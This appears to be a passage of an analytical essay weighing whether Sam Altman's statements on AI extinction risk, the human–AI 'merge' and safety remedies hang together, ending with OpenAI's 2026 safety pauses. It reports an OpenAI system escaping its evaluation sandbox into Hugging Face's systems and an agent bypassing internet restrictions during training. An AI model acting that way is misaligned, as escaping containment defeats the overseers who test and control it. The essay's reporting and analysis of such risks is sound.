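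Torres argues that people and AI can become "one team", as Altman hopes, only if they become the same kind of being. An AI cannot turn into a biological human, so humans would have to become digital. Digital people would be a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Torres adds that many people would not want this, and that the billionaires who control the technology would probably not offer it to everyone.

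There is some evidence that Altman finds this future attractive. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, which was to upload human brains into the cloud. Two years later he signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

But the inference holds only if "merge" means complete digitisation, and Altman's post says that it "can take a lot of forms". His two examples are plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", neither of which would end the species. He also counts our use of phones as part of the merge, and that hasn't ended the species either. He implied that there are alternatives to uploading when he called it the "full-on-crazy version". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes a company pursuing one of them, Merge Labs,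 which has $252 million and works on connecting brains to computers.

Torres (2026) replies in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* that friendship with a chatbot doesn't sound like a true merge, but treats it, like students letting AI do their thinking, as a first step towards uploading. That may be right, but people who take the first step don't have to go on to upload themselves. People have long used glasses and pacemakers without ceasing to be human. The argument about "one team" is also weak, because Altman describes a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and members of different species can care about each other.

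Truthdig also attributes to Altman the view that people who refuse to merge will be enslaved. But in 2016 he said that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a world where no merge happens, not individuals who decline to merge. Torres's worry about those individuals is still reasonable, since Altman's post does not discuss them.

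The link to the 2023 remark is even weaker, because Altman did not mention merging when he described the good case that January. Torres has to assume that he still had the 2017 blog post in mind. If that assumption and the rest of the argument are right, Altman was describing two ways for humanity to end, and "lights out" was the one he disliked. That would be a serious objection to his aims, but it would not be a reason to think he exaggerated the bad case.

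## Altman's later statements, and whether they contradict the remark

If Altman exaggerated in January 2023, or has changed his mind since, his later statements ought to show it. Some are cheerful and others grave, which may mean that his beliefs have changed or that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. The statements may also be consistent and only seem to conflict.

### The statements in order

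Altman attached no probability to any of these statements. A dash means that he offered no remedy with the words quoted.

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Danger named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Blog post, "Planning for AGI and beyond" | A misaligned superintelligent AGI could do the world "grievous harm", and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead | Misalignment; concentrated power | Gradual release |
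| Nov 2023 | Hard Fork podcast | He does not think "we're all going to go extinct" | Significant harm from future systems | Testing and regulation of the most capable models |
| Sep 2024 | Essay, "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence may be a few thousand days away | Lost jobs; scarce computing power | More chips and energy |
| Jun 2025 | Essay, "The Gentle Singularity" | "The takeoff has started" | Misalignment; concentrated power | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |
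| Oct 2025 | Interview | "Yes", superintelligence is still the greatest threat to mankind's existence | Superintelligence in general | — |
| Oct 2025 | Talk with Tyler Cowen | Models might "accidentally take over the world" | Unintended mass persuasion | — |
| Aug 2026 | David Senra's podcast | Fear of AI leads some people to trade away too much liberty | Loss of control; concentrated power | Keep people in control of the future |
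| Sep 2026 | Fortune interview | OpenAI must be willing to pause or hold back models | Loss of control | Safety cases; common standards |
| Oct 2026 | Politico interview | The world should accept "some bad things" | "Really catastrophic risks" | Strict rules for those risks, lighter ones elsewhere |
| Nov 2026 | Raj Shamani's podcast | People might cede control and be unable to get it back | Loss of control; concentrated power | — |

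Several of these statements read differently next to the question that prompted them. The one that seems furthest from "lights out" comes from The New York Times' *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), a podcast recorded that November, two days before OpenAI's board fired him. One of the hosts had just put to Altman the critics' charge that OpenAI was lying about extinction to win rules that would hold back smaller competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had said something similar. Altman replied, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicted "the best world ever". But he added that future systems could be "capable of significant harm", and near the end he said that AI could be "quite disastrous" if people were not careful. Quoting only his first sentence makes him sound as if he had dismissed the danger.

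The origin of the one-word answer from October 2025 is less clear. ControlAI gives the month and paraphrases the question. The interviewer may have been Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, who discussed the perils of AI with Altman in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the first episode of his podcast MD MEETS.

Altman was imitating people he disagrees with when he said in August 2026, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he said this reasoning becomes "a way to justify a lot of power seeking behavior". He then mocked a bargain in which AI companies give the "peasants" a cure for cancer and make all the decisions themselves. Altman named nobody, but SiliconANGLE took his target to be Dario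 Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Altman also discussed Anthropic in October, when Politico asked him how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety (TechSpot, *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening*, 2026). *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports much of his answer. Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between the companies. He understood why some people think a technology this dangerous should belong to a single lab in San Francisco, which would dole out the benefits, but he called that a "completely unacceptable trade-off". He wanted protection against "really catastrophic risks", but he would not accept a deal that promised no major hacks, no scams and no misuse at all, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. He also backed Amodei's call for companies to cooperate in slowing down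 the most advanced models. The headline *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) leaves out all of this.

### Did he change his mind?

Altman does not seem to have changed his mind about how bad the worst case is. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and with his "Yes" ten years later he ranked it the same. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him in November 2026 on the possibility that people "intentionally or accidentally" cede the future to systems far more capable than they are. He raised the same worry about irreversible mistakes in January 2023.

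He does seem to have changed his mind about how close the danger is. "The Intelligence Age" discussed jobs and computing power but did not mention extinction. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that superintelligence was near and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Fifteen months later he told Axios (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities, that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

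Altman did not contradict himself by becoming more worried, because events had given him reason to. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was evaluating it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman considers this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He also told the magazine that he had not expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, so soon.

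Without a number from Altman, it is impossible to say whether he thinks catastrophe is more likely than he did in 2023, and he has complained about people who give one. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes his regret, on Senra's podcast, that AI developers say "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and then race ahead anyway. (Amodei had given 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly".) Altman objected that the field had frightened people without explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harm, but he did not say the figure was wrong. On Hard Fork in 2023 he had made nearly the opposite complaint, that technology companies often talked only about the good.

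### Did he suit his audience?

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz called "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". It reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent memos to board members before the board fired Altman in November 2023. In one, Sutskever seemed worried about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". Altman returned within days, after investors and employees campaigned for him.

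Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discuss how Altman sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. The description of *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman's Trust Problem*, another interview with the two reporters, mentions Altman's "talent for telling different audiences different things". Sutskever was a party to the dispute, but he had also worked closely with Altman for years, so his complaint deserves some weight. But it doesn't show which of Altman's statements about AI were tailored to their audience.

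A few of Altman's later statements look as if they might have been tailored to his audience. When the comedian Theo Von raised a series of doubts about AI in July 2025, Altman agreed with almost all of them while staying hopeful, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compares his grave words of September 2026 with his enthusiasm, four days later, for the small businesses that AI would make possible. However, he said both things to Axios, and the subject had changed more than the audience.

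Altman's talk with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), is harder to explain as flattery. It was recorded at the Progress Conference, where most of the audience presumably welcomes new technology. Cowen asked about chatbots that feed people's delusions. Altman called that a very small problem, then raised one he found "much scarier". He said most thinkers on AI safety worry about either bad people using AI or a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. He was thinking of a model that nearly everyone talks to, that keeps learning from those conversations, and that might subtly convince the whole world of something without intending anything. Cowen replied that he finds people hard to persuade, and Altman said, "I hope you're right."

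Altman told Hard Fork's listeners about both the best world ever and disaster, just as he had told the StrictlyVC audience about both the good case and the bad one. He may well stress one or the other depending on who is listening, as a salesman would, but he could still believe both.

### Can all the statements be true?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 2%, the chance of a disappointing but survivable future at 8%, and the chance of a wonderful future at 90%. That person could say almost everything Altman has said:

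- "Lights out for all of us" describes the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.
- "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" is a forecast, and on these numbers it has a 98% chance of being right.
- The "Yes" of October 2025 ranks threats. A 2% risk can be the greatest threat to humanity's existence if pandemics, nuclear war and everything else are each less likely to end it.
- Accepting "some bad things" concerns scams and hacks, which don't enter into the 2%.

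Altman also attached a condition in November 2023, when he said that AI could be disastrous "if we're not careful". This can make the same person sound alarmed or relaxed. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if developers are careless and 1% if they are careful, and that he is 95% sure they will be careful. His overall estimate is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%,

or about 2%. He might warn loudly about the 20% to keep developers careful, and still predict a good outcome because he expects them to listen. If a series of accidents cut his confidence in them to 50%, the estimate would become

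0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

His view of how dangerous careless development is would not have changed at all.

This defence of Altman is sound, and his statements can all be sincere, but they don't show whether his private estimate of the chance of extinction is closer to 2% or to 40%. Any estimate below 50% makes "I don't think we're all going to go extinct" a fair statement of what he expects. The public would still want to know the estimate, because at 40%, telling people that "it's going to be great" would mislead them badly, as it would if a surgeon said it before an operation with a 40% chance of killing the patient.

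One of Altman's statements, taken literally, conflicts with his forecast of November 2023. In 2015 he joked that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, which puts the chance above 50%, while the forecast puts it below 50%. Either he became much more optimistic over those eight years or, more plausibly, the line was mostly a joke. His 2015 blog post does not conflict with the forecast, because there "probably" applied to the ranking of threats, not to the end of the world.

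### What did shift

In January 2023, Altman was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse. By September 2026, he was writing on X that AI could go very badly either if humans lost control of it or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He wanted a "narrow middle path" between these outcomes, with safety techniques that "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities".

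Altman had already named both dangers in a single sentence he published in February 2023, six weeks after the "lights out" remark, so the change is one of emphasis. The ruler he feared then was an autocratic regime, but by 2026 it could also be a company. The broader version helps Altman in his argument with Anthropic, although it describes OpenAI just as well. The Next Web also found that the pitch he mocked in August resembled one of his own, since he had written a year earlier that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer.

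By contrast, Altman has become more tolerant of misuse. It was the danger he could see clearly in 2023, but in October 2026 he considered some of it worth accepting. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because in 2023 he was imagining someone with a "super powerful" system, which might fall under the catastrophic risks he still wants to prevent. Still, a listener in 2023 would hardly have expected him to speak of misuse so calmly later.

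Altman has continued to expect that a disaster would be accidental. He described accidental misuse in 2023 and an accidental takeover to Cowen, and he told Shamani that people might give up control without meaning to.

Altman's proposed remedy has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2023 he relied on gradual release, but he now says that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. According to Fortune, he says the safety case must show that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with what they intend. The July escape illustrates why gradual release was not enough. The system got out during an evaluation, before anyone had released it, and a release policy cannot prevent that.

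### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has acted on some of this. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was tightening its sandboxes and network access and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. A month later, an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI halted the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk", published in November, gives the dates of this second pause as 20 September to 1 October.

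In October, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell 2026). The company has also promised to argue for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop".

These pauses are better evidence of Altman's sincerity than anything he said in interviews, because they delayed OpenAI's work while it was racing competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. They also match the distinction he drew for Politico, since the company stopped work over a containment failure, not scams. But OpenAI paused only after its systems had got out, and the September incident came after it had promised to tighten network access. A company worried only about lawsuits and bad publicity might also have paused at that point.

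The safety cases could matter more than the pauses, since they are supposed to come before an accident. But their value depends on who judges them, because if OpenAI alone decides when the evidence is good enough, the public has to trust the company's judgement.
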